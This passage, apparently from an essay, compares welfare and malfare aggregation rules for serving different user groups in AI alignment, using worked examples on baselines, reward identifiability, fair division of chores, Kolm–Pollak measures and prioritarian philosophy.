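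At moderate values, β can decide which system ranks first. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 subtracts 0.8 from every utility, so systems C and D at β = 0.2 have the same losses as A and B at β = 1. Nash welfare favours the more equal system when β is below 0.51 and the system with the higher average when β is above it. A developer who reports only "we maximised Nash welfare" has left out the value of β, which could reverse the result.

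### Is malfare a welfare function after all?

Minimising malfare is also maximising something, namely minus the malfare. One can write that quantity as a function of utilities:

V(u) = β − (Σ w_i (β − u_i)^p)^(1/p)

For β = 1 and p = 2, V is 0.865 for system A and 0.890 for system B, so choosing the system with the higher V selects B, as minimising malfare does.

V looks much like a welfare function. For utilities from 0 to β, it rises when any group's utility rises, and it doesn't depend on the groups' names or on how finely the developer divides them. It is continuous and satisfies independence of unconcerned groups. When p is at least 1, narrowing a gap between two groups never lowers V, because moving utility to the worse-served group is the same as moving disutility away from it. If every group has a utility of 0.7, V is also 0.7.

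The axiom that V fails is scale invariance measured from zero utility. Suppose every utility in the first example falls to a tenth of its value while β stays at 1. System A now gives the two groups 0.099 and 0.081, and system B gives both groups 0.089. Malfare with p = 2 is 0.9100 for A and 0.9110 for B, so minimising malfare now favours A instead of B. Nash welfare favours A both before and after the change.

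Nash welfare fails the mirror-image test. Multiplying every loss in the first example by five gives A losses of 0.05 and 0.95, and B losses of 0.55 and 0.55. B still has lower malfare, but the option with higher Nash welfare changes from A to B (0.218 for A and 0.450 for B).

The two framings therefore differ in only one axiom. Both require the ranking to stay the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number, but welfare functions measure scores from zero utility and malfare functions measure them from zero loss. Cousins's theorem is correct about the two families of functions, but it does not show that malfare expresses a concern that welfare economics cannot represent. Someone who drops scale invariance from zero utility and keeps every other axiom can accept all of malfare's rankings as judgements about welfare. The disagreement is then about whether rankings should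 be invariant to scaling from zero utility, from zero loss, or from neither.

### Measuring inequality in health or in illness

Health economists faced the same problem two decades before the word "malfare" appeared. Many measures of health have an upper limit, so researchers can measure either people's level of health (*attainment*) or how far it falls below the limit (*shortfall*). If one region vaccinates 99% of its children and another vaccinates 90%, the first region's coverage is only 1.1 times the second's, but the share of unvaccinated children is ten times as high in the second region.

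*On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of the SF-36, a standard health survey. It used the *concentration index*, which measures how strongly health is associated with income, relative to average health. Replacing health with morbidity reversed the ranking of the two countries on two of the eight scales. The ranking did not reverse under a version of the index that uses absolute differences.

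*When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) illustrates the discrepancy with five people whose life expectancy rises with income. The concentration index is 0.095 for their life expectancies and −0.152 for the years by which they fall short of 120. The sign changes because ill health is concentrated among the poor. The index is also larger in size for the shortfalls, because it divides the same differences between people by an average of 46.2 years instead of 73.8. This makes the same inequality look 60% larger.

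Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, called the classical measures one-sided and derived two that give the same result for attainments and shortfalls. Chakravarty, Chattopadhyay and D'Ambrosio (2015), in *On a Family of Achievement and Shortfall Inequality Indices*, report that these are the variance and an absolute version of the Gini index, and they construct a larger family from the gaps between every pair of people. The gap between two people is the same whether it is measured in attainments or shortfalls, so any index that depends only on these gaps gives the same result for both.

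Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, required only that a country with more attainment inequality than another also have more shortfall inequality, not that the two inequalities have equal values. They proved that no relative index, which stays the same when all scores grow in proportion, can meet this requirement. Some absolute indices, which stay the same when everyone's score rises by the same amount, can. Among indices that can be split into inequality within and between subgroups, only the variance meets it. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, proved that any single index that always ranks attainments and shortfalls alike must also give them equal values.

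These theorems concern inequality alone, whereas welfare and malfare combine inequality with the average. They apply to power-mean welfare through Atkinson's index, which gives the percentage that this kind of welfare deducts from the average. Atkinson's index is relative, meaning that it stays the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number, so it cannot treat utilities and losses alike.

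Lambert and Zheng also explain why we should not expect full symmetry between attainments and shortfalls. Economists often want a transfer between two people to matter more when both are badly off than when both are well off, even if the gap between them is the same. They call this *transfer sensitivity*. A formula that gives extra weight to low scores has this property when applied to attainments. When the same formula is applied to shortfalls, the low scores belong to the healthiest people, so they get the extra weight. Lambert and Zheng conclude that the ordinary transfer principle makes sense for both goods and bads, but transfer sensitivity does not.

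As a result, minimising malfare can favour closing a gap between well-served groups over closing an equal gap between poorly served ones. Suppose that four groups of equal size have utilities of 0.99, 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01, and that a developer can equalise either the top pair or the bottom pair without changing the average. Nash welfare favours equalising the bottom pair, as does every other power-mean welfare function with an exponent below 1. Malfare favours the bottom pair only if p is above 2. At p = 2 the two options tie, and between 1 and 2 malfare favours the top pair. At p = 1.5, closing the top gap lowers the sum of the powered losses by about three times as much as closing the bottom gap. A developer who chooses a mild exponent such as 1.5 as a cautious step away from the average may not expect this. With an exponent between 1 and 2, the rule still gives the worst-served group the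 most weight, but it gives less weight to a gap between groups when their losses are larger.

Researchers disagree about whether attainment and shortfall measures should agree. Clarke and colleagues saw them as two descriptions of the same facts, which suggests that they should. Bosmans (2013), in *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, splits this demand into two requirements. The first is that someone who judges country X to be more unequal than country Y should not change their mind when the same data are described as shortfalls instead of attainments. The second is that the same formula must apply to both attainments and shortfalls. Bosmans finds the first compelling but the second too demanding. Without the second, the restrictions on inequality measures disappear, because one can pair any attainment measure with a different shortfall measure that produces the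 same ranking.

V does the same for malfare. A developer who accepts malfare's rankings of losses can express them consistently in terms of utility, as long as the formula changes too. The developer is inconsistent only if they apply a power mean to losses in one case and to utilities in another, and assume that both reflect the same values. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* makes the corresponding point about health, that relative measures of attainments and of shortfalls reflect different judgements about what the better-off and the worse-off deserve.

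The choice of measure can also change whether inequality appears to have risen or fallen over time. Permanyer and colleagues tracked differences between countries in hepatitis B immunisation from 1990 to 2012, as average coverage rose from near zero to about 90%. Relative inequality fell throughout. Absolute inequality rose until average coverage was about halfway, then fell. A third measure, which divides inequality by the maximum possible at a given average, was stable at first and then fell.

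### Sharing goods and sharing chores

A different asymmetry appears in fair division, the study of how to share items among people who value them differently. The items may be goods, such as heirlooms, or bads, such as household chores. Economists often recommend the *competitive rule*. For goods, everyone gets the same budget of play money, and the rule sets prices so that everyone can buy their favourite bundle they can afford, with nothing left over. For chores, each chore pays a set price, and everyone must earn the same amount, choosing the least unpleasant way to do so.

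For goods, under common assumptions about preferences, the competitive rule maximises the product of people's utilities. It therefore gives the same result as Nash welfare with equal weights, and only one set of utilities is possible. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) found that for bads, the competitive divisions are instead the critical points of the product of disutilities among efficient divisions. These include local maxima and local minima, and there may be many of them.

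One of their examples has two people and three chores, which they can split.

| | Chore a | Chore b | Chore c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's disutility | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2's disutility | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Four outcomes are competitive, with disutilities of (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.83). In the first three, person 1 does chore a and person 2 does chore b, and the outcomes differ only in who does chore c. If the same numbers were utilities from three goods, the only competitive outcome would give each person a utility of 3.

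Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the competitive outcome with the largest product of disutilities, which here is 1.5 each. But the number of competitive outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of people and chores. With three or more people, any method that selects one efficient division in which nobody envies anyone else will sometimes change its choice abruptly when people's reported dislikes change only slightly. Under the competitive rule for goods, nobody loses when there is more to share, but for chores, no rule that selects a single outcome and guarantees everyone a fair share can ensure that nobody loses when there is less work.

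Treating exemption from a chore as a good does not remove the difference between chores and goods when more than two people share the chore. Two people who share one unit of a chore also share one unit of exemption from it, and among n people there are n − 1 units of exemption. Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that the symmetry fails with more people because nobody can use more than one unit of exemption from the same chore, while ordinary goods have no such limit. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020) also gives a counterexample to the idea that one can reduce bads to goods.

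Even with two people, the conversion brings back the problem of β. Measuring exemptions as goods means taking each person's disutility from doing every chore, 5 for person 1 and 4 for person 2, and subtracting the disutility of the chores they actually do. Maximising the product of these differences gives the outcome (2, 1), in which person 1 does all of chores a and c. Suppose person 1's dislike of chore b were 1.5 instead of 3. Person 1 would still do none of chore b, but would do only a quarter of chore c. The stronger dislike of chore b gives person 1 a larger notional benefit from avoiding it, and the rule assigns person 1 extra work in return. The competitive rule avoids this, because making a chore more unpleasant to someone who does none of it leaves the outcomes unchanged.

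The egalitarian approach carries over from goods to bads much better than the competitive approach. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016), the same four economists rescale each person's scores so that receiving all the items counts as 1, then look for an efficient division that makes the scores as equal as possible. For chores, this rule mirrors the one for goods, always gives a single set of disutilities, and responds smoothly to changes in preferences. They conclude that it is the more practical rule for chores, although they prefer the competitive rule for goods.

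Minimising malfare does not produce the multiple outcomes that the competitive rule does. In the example with three chores, minimising malfare with p = 2 and equal weights gives only 1.5 each. However, malfare also lacks a counterpart to Nash welfare, whose ranking stays the same when each group's utilities are rescaled separately. As with Nash welfare, the power mean of disutilities with this property has p = 0, but the transfer principle excludes that value for malfare, and minimising it here would give every chore to one person. The competitive rule for chores keeps the property by accepting critical points instead of a minimum, which leads to several answers. A developer who favours Nash welfare because the groups' scales may not be comparable will therefore find no malfare function with the same property.

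## From what baseline should a group's harm be measured?

A malfare function needs a point at which a group counts as unharmed, and moving that point can change which system ranks first. Training losses already have a zero, but a loss above zero does not always mean that anyone is badly served. A developer could instead measure harm from the best system available for the group, from the model people already use, or from a random choice between answers. Anyone who gives priority to worse-served groups has to choose a baseline, but someone who minimises the plain average does not, because moving one group's zero changes every system's average by the same amount.

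### Four candidates for zero

Suppose two systems predict which of two answers a user will prefer, and the loss is the cross-entropy of their predictions. Members of group 1 choose the more popular answer about 71% of the time, and nothing in the prompts helps to predict the exceptions. A system therefore does best by always giving the more popular answer a probability of 71%, which results in an average loss of 0.60. Members of group 2 choose the more popular answer 95% of the time, so their lowest achievable loss is 0.20.

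System X gives the two groups losses of 0.62 and 0.50, and system Y gives them 0.66 and 0.25. The existing model's losses are 0.64 and 0.30. The coin-flip baseline, which predicts 50% every time, has a loss of 0.69 for both groups. The table subtracts each baseline from the systems' losses, so a negative number means the group does better than the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline loss (groups 1 and 2) | Harm under X | Harm under Y | Lower highest harm |
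|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero loss | 0 and 0 | 0.62 and 0.50 | 0.66 and 0.25 | X |
| Best system for the group | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.02 and 0.30 | 0.06 and 0.05 | Y |
| Existing model | 0.64 and 0.30 | −0.02 and 0.20 | 0.02 and −0.05 | Y |
| Random choice | 0.69 and 0.69 | −0.07 and −0.19 | −0.03 and −0.44 | X |

Measuring from zero loss counts every uncertain prediction as a harm, even if no system could avoid it. Group 1 has the higher loss under both systems, so the egalitarian rule selects X, which lowers group 1's loss by 0.04 compared with the other system but raises group 2's by 0.25. Yet even a system built for group 1 alone would leave its loss at 0.60. Group 1's members may also label noisily because they hardly care which answer they get, in which case their high loss doesn't mean they are served badly.

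*Regret* is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any available system could give it, so it counts only avoidable loss as harm. Most of group 1's loss is unavoidable, so its regret is small under both systems, and minimising the highest regret selects Y. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses the highest regret across annotator types as its fairness criterion. The two baselines lead to different choices only when the developer gives the worst-served group strong priority. For groups of equal size, minimising malfare measured from zero loss selects Y up to an exponent of about 4.8 and X above it, while minimising malfare calculated from regret selects Y at every exponent.

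If the baseline is the existing model, a group is harmed when a new system serves it worse than the old one did. This fits the complaint of users who relied on a product and lost something they valued. But it also protects the way the existing model treats each group, even if that treatment is unfair. If that model had given group 2 a loss of 0.90, system X's 0.50 would count as a large benefit, even though another system could reduce the loss to 0.20. This baseline also makes the egalitarian rule very conservative. The existing model harms nobody by definition, so a developer who minimises the highest harm can replace it only with a system that leaves every group at least as well off, which neither X nor Y does. RLHF already penalises drift from the existing model, but in the formula that Halpern and colleagues set out, the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities of responses move,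 not on who gains or loses.

A random baseline treats doing worse than chance as harm. A coin flip has the same loss for both groups here, so using it as the baseline leads to the same choice as using zero loss. The two baselines can lead to different choices when the developer measures how much people care about the answers instead of how predictable their choices are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's welfare as the utility that a model's choices add compared with choosing at random between two options. People with stronger preferences can therefore gain or lose more. Gains and losses are also symmetric, because reversing all of the model's choice probabilities would have exactly the opposite effect on everyone. The weakness of this baseline is that it depends on the options, so giving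 the milder of two insulting answers counts as a benefit.

Regret is never negative, so a developer can use it directly in a power mean. The last two baselines produce negative scores whenever a group does better than the baseline. The developer must then either count all improvements as zero harm, which ignores their size, or use a rule that accepts negative scores.

### Should unavoidable loss count?

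The main objection to regret is that it depends on systems that nobody intends to use. Suppose a researcher builds a system, Z, that uses each user's region as an input. Part of group 1's apparent noise turns out to be disagreement between regions, and Z cuts that group's loss to 0.30. But Z gives group 2 a loss of 0.90, so nobody would deploy it. Z still lowers the best loss available to group 1, so that group's regret rises to 0.32 under X and 0.36 under Y. The highest regret is now lower under X, so the developer should switch from Y to X, even though neither system has changed.

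A defender of regret can reply that Z strengthens group 1's complaint by showing that some of its loss, which had looked unavoidable, can be avoided. This reply is convincing if the developer could give group 1 some of Z's benefit without harming group 2, but much less so if group 1 can gain only at group 2's expense.

The second case resembles what philosophers call expensive tastes, which take unusually large resources to satisfy. Suppose two groups each reject 40% of a system's answers. No available system could do better for the first group. The second has specialised requirements, and a system that devoted most of its training to them would cut that group's rejections to 5%. The second group's regret is therefore 35 percentage points and the first group's is zero, so the group with expensive tastes gets all the priority, although both are equally dissatisfied.

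Measuring from zero does not solve this problem, because it favours groups that are impossible to please. In the original example, group 2 would have to accept a large loss for a tiny gain to group 1. A developer who uses regret can at least limit the influence of expensive tastes by deciding in advance which systems count as available. For example, it could count only systems it could train on the same budget without pushing any other group's loss above some threshold.

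The better choice depends on why a group's lowest achievable loss is high. If its members answer at random, regret correctly excludes that noise. If the same 0.60 arises because nobody has collected good data in the group's language, regret hides the neglect, because a poor system counts as serving the group perfectly until somebody builds a better one. Asking the same annotators the same questions twice would help tell the two cases apart, since people who answer at random will often change their answers.

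### What can comparisons reveal about a group's reward?

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so it predicts the same choices whether a group's rewards for two answers are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the zero level of a learned reward is arbitrary for each prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even a perfect fit to a group's choices determines the rewards only up to an added constant. With several groups, each has its own unknown constant.

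Suppose two groups are the same size. Group 1's rewards for answers y and z are 1 and 3, and group 2's are 5 and 2. Adding 4 to both of group 1's rewards changes which answer some rules select, even though every predicted choice stays the same.

| Rule | Original rewards: y, z | After adding 4 for group 1: y, z | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 1, 2 | 5, 2 | z, then y |
| Product of rewards (Nash welfare) | 5, 6 | 25, 14 | z, then y |
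| Average reward | 3, 2.5 | 5, 4.5 | y both times |

The average survives this change, but it depends on another assumption. A more general form of the Bradley–Terry model divides the difference in rewards by a noise parameter, s:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))/s))

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the standard model is the special case where s is 1. A reward difference of 2 with s = 1 predicts the same choices as a difference of 4 with s = 2, so a group that cares a lot but chooses carelessly looks the same as one that cares less but chooses carefully. If group 1 is the careless one, it actually gains 4 points from z while group 2 loses 3, and the average favours z after all. Averaging fitted rewards assumes that every group chooses equally consistently.

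Limited attention has a similar effect. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* studies annotators who notice only part of what matters to them and otherwise rely on defaults, such as preferring concise answers. A Bradley–Terry reward can fit these defaults perfectly, and without further assumptions, comparisons are not enough to distinguish them from what people would want on reflection.

Developers who do not record who made each comparison know even less. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that anonymous comparisons cannot show which answer has the highest average reward. For example, two equally large types of user might together choose one answer over another two-thirds of the time. If both types choose it two-thirds of the time, its average lead in reward is 0.69. If one type chooses it 97% of the time and the other 37%,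 the combined data look the same, but the average lead is 1.41.

Richer data can solve part of the problem. Chidambaram and colleagues show that when each user provides only a limited amount of data, rankings of three or more responses identify the hidden preferences in a population, but comparisons between two responses do not, even with unlimited users. However, the usual models of rankings also depend only on differences in reward, so rankings help a developer discover what types of people there are, but not where the zero point of each type's reward scale lies.

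### Which rules survive which comparisons?

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based only on individual preference orderings can meet four modest conditions at once: handling any combination of preferences, following unanimous preferences, ranking two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two, and not giving one person complete control. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from orderings to utilities, which let economists ask how much information about those utilities a rule needs.

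The method is to list the changes to utilities that preserve all the meaningful information, then require that none of them affect the ranking of outcomes. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the resulting theorems.

| What is unknown | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's zero and unit | a_i + b_i u_i | One group decides |
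| Each group's zero, and a shared unit | a_i + b u_i | Weighted sums |
| Each group's unit | b_i u_i | Weighted Nash welfare |
| A shared zero and a shared unit | a + b u_i | Gini-type rules, including the plain average |
| A shared unit | b u_i | Power means |
| A shared zero | a + u_i | Kolm–Pollak rules and the plain average |

All these theorems assume that unanimous preferences decide the ranking of outcomes, and that the ranking of any two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two. The theorems in every row but the first also assume continuity. Those in the last three rows also assume symmetry between groups, the transfer principle and some form of independence of unconcerned groups. If independence holds only for changes that keep the groups in the same order, the formulas in the last two rows also have rank-weighted versions. The formulas in those two rows build on *Ratio-Scale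 and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1982).

A short argument by John Milnor shows why a developer can compare only sums of utilities when each group's utilities include a separate unknown constant. Suppose one outcome gives two equal groups utilities of 1 and 5, and another gives them 2 and 4. Subtract 1 from group 1's utility and 4 from group 2's in both outcomes. The utilities become (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ only in the groups' names, so a rule that treats the groups alike must rank the outcomes equally. The developer cannot prefer the second outcome for being more equal, because without knowing each group's zero, they cannot tell which group is worse off. Repeating these steps extends the argument to any number of groups. A developer might therefore add up rewards even if they think inequality matters, because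 the data do not support any other rule.

Shirali and colleagues apply this reasoning to alignment and prove that any rule that ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons must be a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. This rules out maximising the lowest reward and maximising Nash welfare. Their theorem assumes that the noise parameter is known. If it can vary between groups in unknown ways, the first row of the table applies, and even sums are not justified.

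Welfare and malfare power means both require a known zero, but comparisons reveal neither zero utility nor zero loss. The power means also require judgements about ratios. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, remarks that people can easily understand the claim that one person is better off than another, but may struggle with the claim that someone is three times as well off.

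Not knowing the zero and unit of utility limits how a society can rank outcomes, even when all groups share the same zero and unit. In an example from Roberts, a society of two people considers utilities of (10, 10) to be as good as (8, 14). It must then consider (9, 12) and (6, 18) as good as (10, 10) too, because stretching or shrinking the deviations from 10 only changes the zero and unit. It therefore cannot decide that small inequalities are acceptable and large ones are not.

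Comparability can also be partial. Sen points out that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without a precise unit for either. In the example with answers y and z, group 1 prefers z by 2 points and group 2 prefers y by 3. The sum favours y unless group 1's noise parameter is more than 1.5 times group 2's. A developer who is confident that the ratio doesn't exceed 1.5 can choose y. Otherwise, the developer has to leave the question open or estimate how likely each case is.

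### Can another outcome replace the missing zero?

Three of the four baselines avoid the problem of unknown constants. Regret, harm relative to the existing model and harm relative to a random choice are all differences between two rewards from the same group, so the constant cancels out. If y and z are the only answers available, y gives the first group a regret of 2 and the second a regret of 0, while z gives them regrets of 0 and 3. These regrets are the same whatever constants the developer adds, so minimising the highest regret always selects y.

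This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only rules that compare two outcomes without using information about others. Regret also uses the best available outcome. Shirali and colleagues note that the Borda count falls outside their theorem for the same reason, since it scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. But they also show that its rankings can depend on which alternatives are sampled. In one example with three responses, raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. System Z affects the choice between X and Y in much the same way.

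Another approach is *relative utilitarianism*, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then adds up the results. This fixes everyone's unit as well as their zero, so a group's general level of consistency no longer matters. But it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. For example, if y and z are the only possible answers, they tie, because each is one group's best and the other's worst. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider relative utilitarianism better suited to judging social outcomes than the Borda count, but note that its rankings sometimes conflict with common ethical intuitions.

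A developer who wants to use power means could collect information about levels directly, for example by asking users whether an answer is better than no answer. Roberts calls this kind of reference point an independent norm, which the developer can set to zero. But the norm has to mean the same for every group, and getting no answer may be a minor inconvenience to someone with a doctor nearby and a serious loss to someone without one.

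### The Kolm–Pollak rule

Sometimes a developer knows the unit of the groups' scores but not where their shared zero lies. Independence of unconcerned groups again leads to a sum, Σ w_i f(s_i), but now it is adding a constant c to every score, instead of multiplying every score, that must do no more than stretch and shift f. Straight lines have this property and give the plain average. Exponentials also have it, because e^(τ(s + c)) = e^(τc) e^(τs). Taking a logarithm at the end returns the result to the units of the scores:

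K_τ(s; w) = (1/τ) ln Σ w_i e^(τ s_i)

Economists call this the Kolm–Pollak form. Adding c to every score adds c to K, so the ranking stays the same, and scores can be negative. K approaches the average score as τ approaches 0 and the highest score as τ approaches infinity. The transfer principle requires a positive τ for disutilities and a negative τ for utilities.

The welfare and malfare versions always agree. If utility is u_i = β − s_i, then welfare with parameter −τ is

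K_(−τ)(u; w) = −(1/τ) ln Σ w_i e^(−τ(β − s_i)) = β − K_τ(s; w)

Maximising the left side is the same as minimising K_τ(s; w), and β has no effect on the ranking.

Nash welfare and malfare with p = 2 disagreed about both pairs of systems in the previous section, A and B, and C and D. With τ = 5, Kolm–Pollak malfare is 0.120 for A and 0.110 for B, and 0.920 for C and 0.910 for D, so B and D, which serve both groups equally, are better whether we measure welfare or malfare. When τ is below about 2.5, A and C are better because their averages are higher. A gain for the worse-served group counts e^(τ × gap) times as much as the same gain for the other group. With τ = 5 and a gap of 0.18, this factor is 2.5 whether both groups are well served or badly served.

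However, if all four groups belong to one population, closing a gap between badly served groups lowers Kolm–Pollak malfare more than closing an equal gap between well-served ones. This is true for every positive τ, whereas for power-mean malfare it is true only when the exponent is above 2.

The disadvantage is that τ depends on the unit. A developer who converts scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale must divide τ by 100 to keep the same ranking. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) draws the same contrast for incomes. The Kolm–Pollak form gives the same ranking when the same amount is added to every income, while the power mean gives the same ranking when every income is multiplied by the same factor. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether the developer is more confident about the scale's zero point or its unit.

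Environmental economists already use the rule for harms. Sheriff and Maguire (2014), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, argue that the usual inequality indexes, including Atkinson's, are unsuitable for bads such as pollution, and that the Kolm–Pollak index is convenient for ranking both goods and bads. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the rule to the distances people travel to services. The result is the distance that, if everyone travelled it, would be as good for the population as the actual distances. If half the residents travel 1 km and half travel 5 km, the average is 3 km, but with τ = 0.5 the result is 3.87 km.

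Machine learning researchers use the same formula, called *exponentially tilted loss*, to make training concentrate on examples or groups with high losses. In each training step, a group's influence is proportional to w_i e^(τ s_i). For system X, with equal groups and τ = 10, group 1's loss of 0.62 gives it 3.3 times the influence of group 2, whose loss is 0.50. Adding the same constant to both losses leaves this ratio unchanged, but subtracting each group's own lowest achievable loss gives regrets of 0.02 and 0.30, and group 2 then has 16 times the influence of group 1.

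## Do arguments about fairness favour counting harms or counting benefits?

Philosophers and economists had argued for decades about how to weigh one person's gain against another's before anyone distinguished malfare from welfare, and most of their arguments fit both framings equally well. The few that favour one framing depend mainly on how bad it is to have a utility of zero and how much it matters to fall slightly short of being fully served.

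### The weighted sum and the worst-off position

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum in 1955. He assumed that the preferences of each person and of society between gambles follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A weighted sum ranks systems the same way whether it counts harms or benefits, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

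Amartya Sen and John Weymark later objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which may differ from how well off they are. Suppose users' well-being is the share of a system's answers they accept. If their choices between gambles follow the logarithm of that share, Harsanyi's sum ranks systems in the same order as Nash welfare. Such users would choose any certain share above zero over a gamble with some chance of a useless system. If their choices instead follow minus the square of the share they reject, the sum ranks systems in the same order as malfare with p = 2. These users would choose an even chance of a perfect or a useless system over a certain rejection rate above 71%. A developer could ask users about such gambles to find out which description fits better. But people's willingness to gamble with their own interests doesn't obviously show how much a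 stranger should lose for their benefit.

John Rawls argued in 1971 that people who chose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would protect the worst-off position. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, describes the resulting *maximin* principle as maximising the expectations of a representative member of the worst-off group. Rawls was concerned with goods such as income and liberties, so applying the principle to satisfaction with a chatbot stretches it. If we apply it anyway, the two framings again give the same result, provided that full service is the same point on the scale for everyone. Any argument for favouring one framing over the other therefore has to concern the rules in between.

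### Where should extra priority begin?

The main philosophical case for those intermediate rules is *prioritarianism*, which Parfit (1995) defines in *Equality or Priority?* as the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He starts with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who has a healthy child and a child with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, which would greatly benefit the healthy child, or to a city, which would give the other child a smaller benefit. A prioritarian may choose the city because the smaller benefit goes to the child who is worse off.

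Prioritarians care about people's absolute levels, not the gaps between them. Parfit compares this to altitude, where people high up find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Parfit also writes that the worse-off are in a bad position because they are "worse off than they might have been". He means only that their disadvantage doesn't consist in a comparison with other people, and is not arguing for measuring shortfalls.

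Power-mean welfare with an exponent below 1 and malfare with an exponent above 1 both satisfy Parfit's definition, because both give more weight to a gain when the recipient is worse off. They differ in how that weight changes as the recipient becomes better off. The table shows how much a small gain counts for groups that accept different shares of a system's answers, compared with the same gain for a group that accepts half.

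| Share of answers the group accepts | Weight under Nash welfare | Weight under malfare with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Under Nash welfare, the weight given to gains grows without limit towards the bottom of the scale, while gains near the top keep about half the weight of gains in the middle. Under malfare, the weight never exceeds 2 at the bottom and falls to zero at the top. Parfit leaves how much priority to give the worse off to judgement, so the definition doesn't favour either pattern.

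Two cases from Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* help to test these arguments. In the first, a council can raise Ann's well-being from 49 to 79, but doing so lowers Bob's from 52 to 48. In the second, Ann's gain is the same, but Bob falls from 4 to 0. Most people would probably help Ann in the first case, and many would protect Bob in the second because he is already so badly off. Power-mean welfare with p = 1/2 gives both answers. If the scale's maximum is 100, malfare with p = 2 helps Ann in both cases, and malfare protects Bob in the second case only when p is above about 3.1. Anyone who shares these judgements therefore has a reason to use a welfare function, or a malfare function with a fairly high exponent. That reason is strong if a score near zero represents a ruined life, but much weaker if it represents a chatbot that someone can ignore.

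Malfare also faces an objection about groups that are already well off. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines offering a luxury to either the rich or the super-rich, and denies that the rich have any special claim to it. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, reports that Crisp uses this "Beverly Hills" case against prioritarianism and proposes a *sufficiency* principle instead, based on compassion for people who are badly off. The case counts more against malfare than against welfare. If two groups accept 90% and 99% of a system's answers, Nash welfare gives a gain to the first group 1.1 times as much weight as the same gain to the second, while malfare with p = 2 gives it ten times as much.

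A developer can meet this objection by changing the level at which disutility is zero. If it is good enough for a group to accept 90% of answers, the group's disutility can be its shortfall from 90%, with no disutility above that level. Economists measure poverty in much the same way. The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke index averages powers of people's shortfalls below a poverty line and counts everyone above the line as having no shortfall. Malfare therefore suits the view that people should have enough, while welfare suits the view that desperate need is most urgent. However, a developer who uses a threshold gives no credit for improvements above it and counts no harm when they are taken away.

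### What can each person object to?

The contractualist T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Philosophers have developed this into the *complaint model*, in which we choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest. Voorhoeve, who argues against the model, describes the strength of a person's objection as depending on both how badly off they would be and how much they would lose compared with their best available option.

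Voorhoeve makes this precise by converting well-being into moral value with a curved function, such as a square root, and defining a complaint as the moral value the person loses. In the first case above, Ann's complaint against losing the 30-point gain is 8.9 − 7 = 1.9, and Bob's complaint against losing 4 points is 7.2 − 6.9 = 0.3. The council should therefore help Ann. A rule based only on the lowest well-being would instead protect Bob, because he would be left at 48 and Ann at 49. In the second case, Bob's complaint grows to 2, just enough to outweigh Ann's.

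Complaints behave like disutilities because they are never negative and are zero when a person could not do better. A developer who minimises the largest complaint is minimising egalitarian malfare, where the disutility is regret measured in moral value. This is the closest any of these theories comes to supporting malfare directly, but it also makes malfare depend on a contested baseline.

Voorhoeve's main counterexample concerns 900 people who live around a circular island and have a disease that gets worse every day. One route, Alpha, reaches them on days 1 to 900. The other, Omega, reaches person 900 first, on day 2, and the others on days 3 to 901. Person 900 would wait 898 days less under Omega, and nobody else would wait more than two days longer, so Omega is the right choice under the complaint model. Yet if the waits under each route are ranked from shortest to longest, every wait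 under Omega is one day longer than the corresponding wait under Alpha. Voorhoeve concludes that we should reject the model, along with a variant by David Brink in which smaller complaints can outweigh a larger one only if they are close to it in size.

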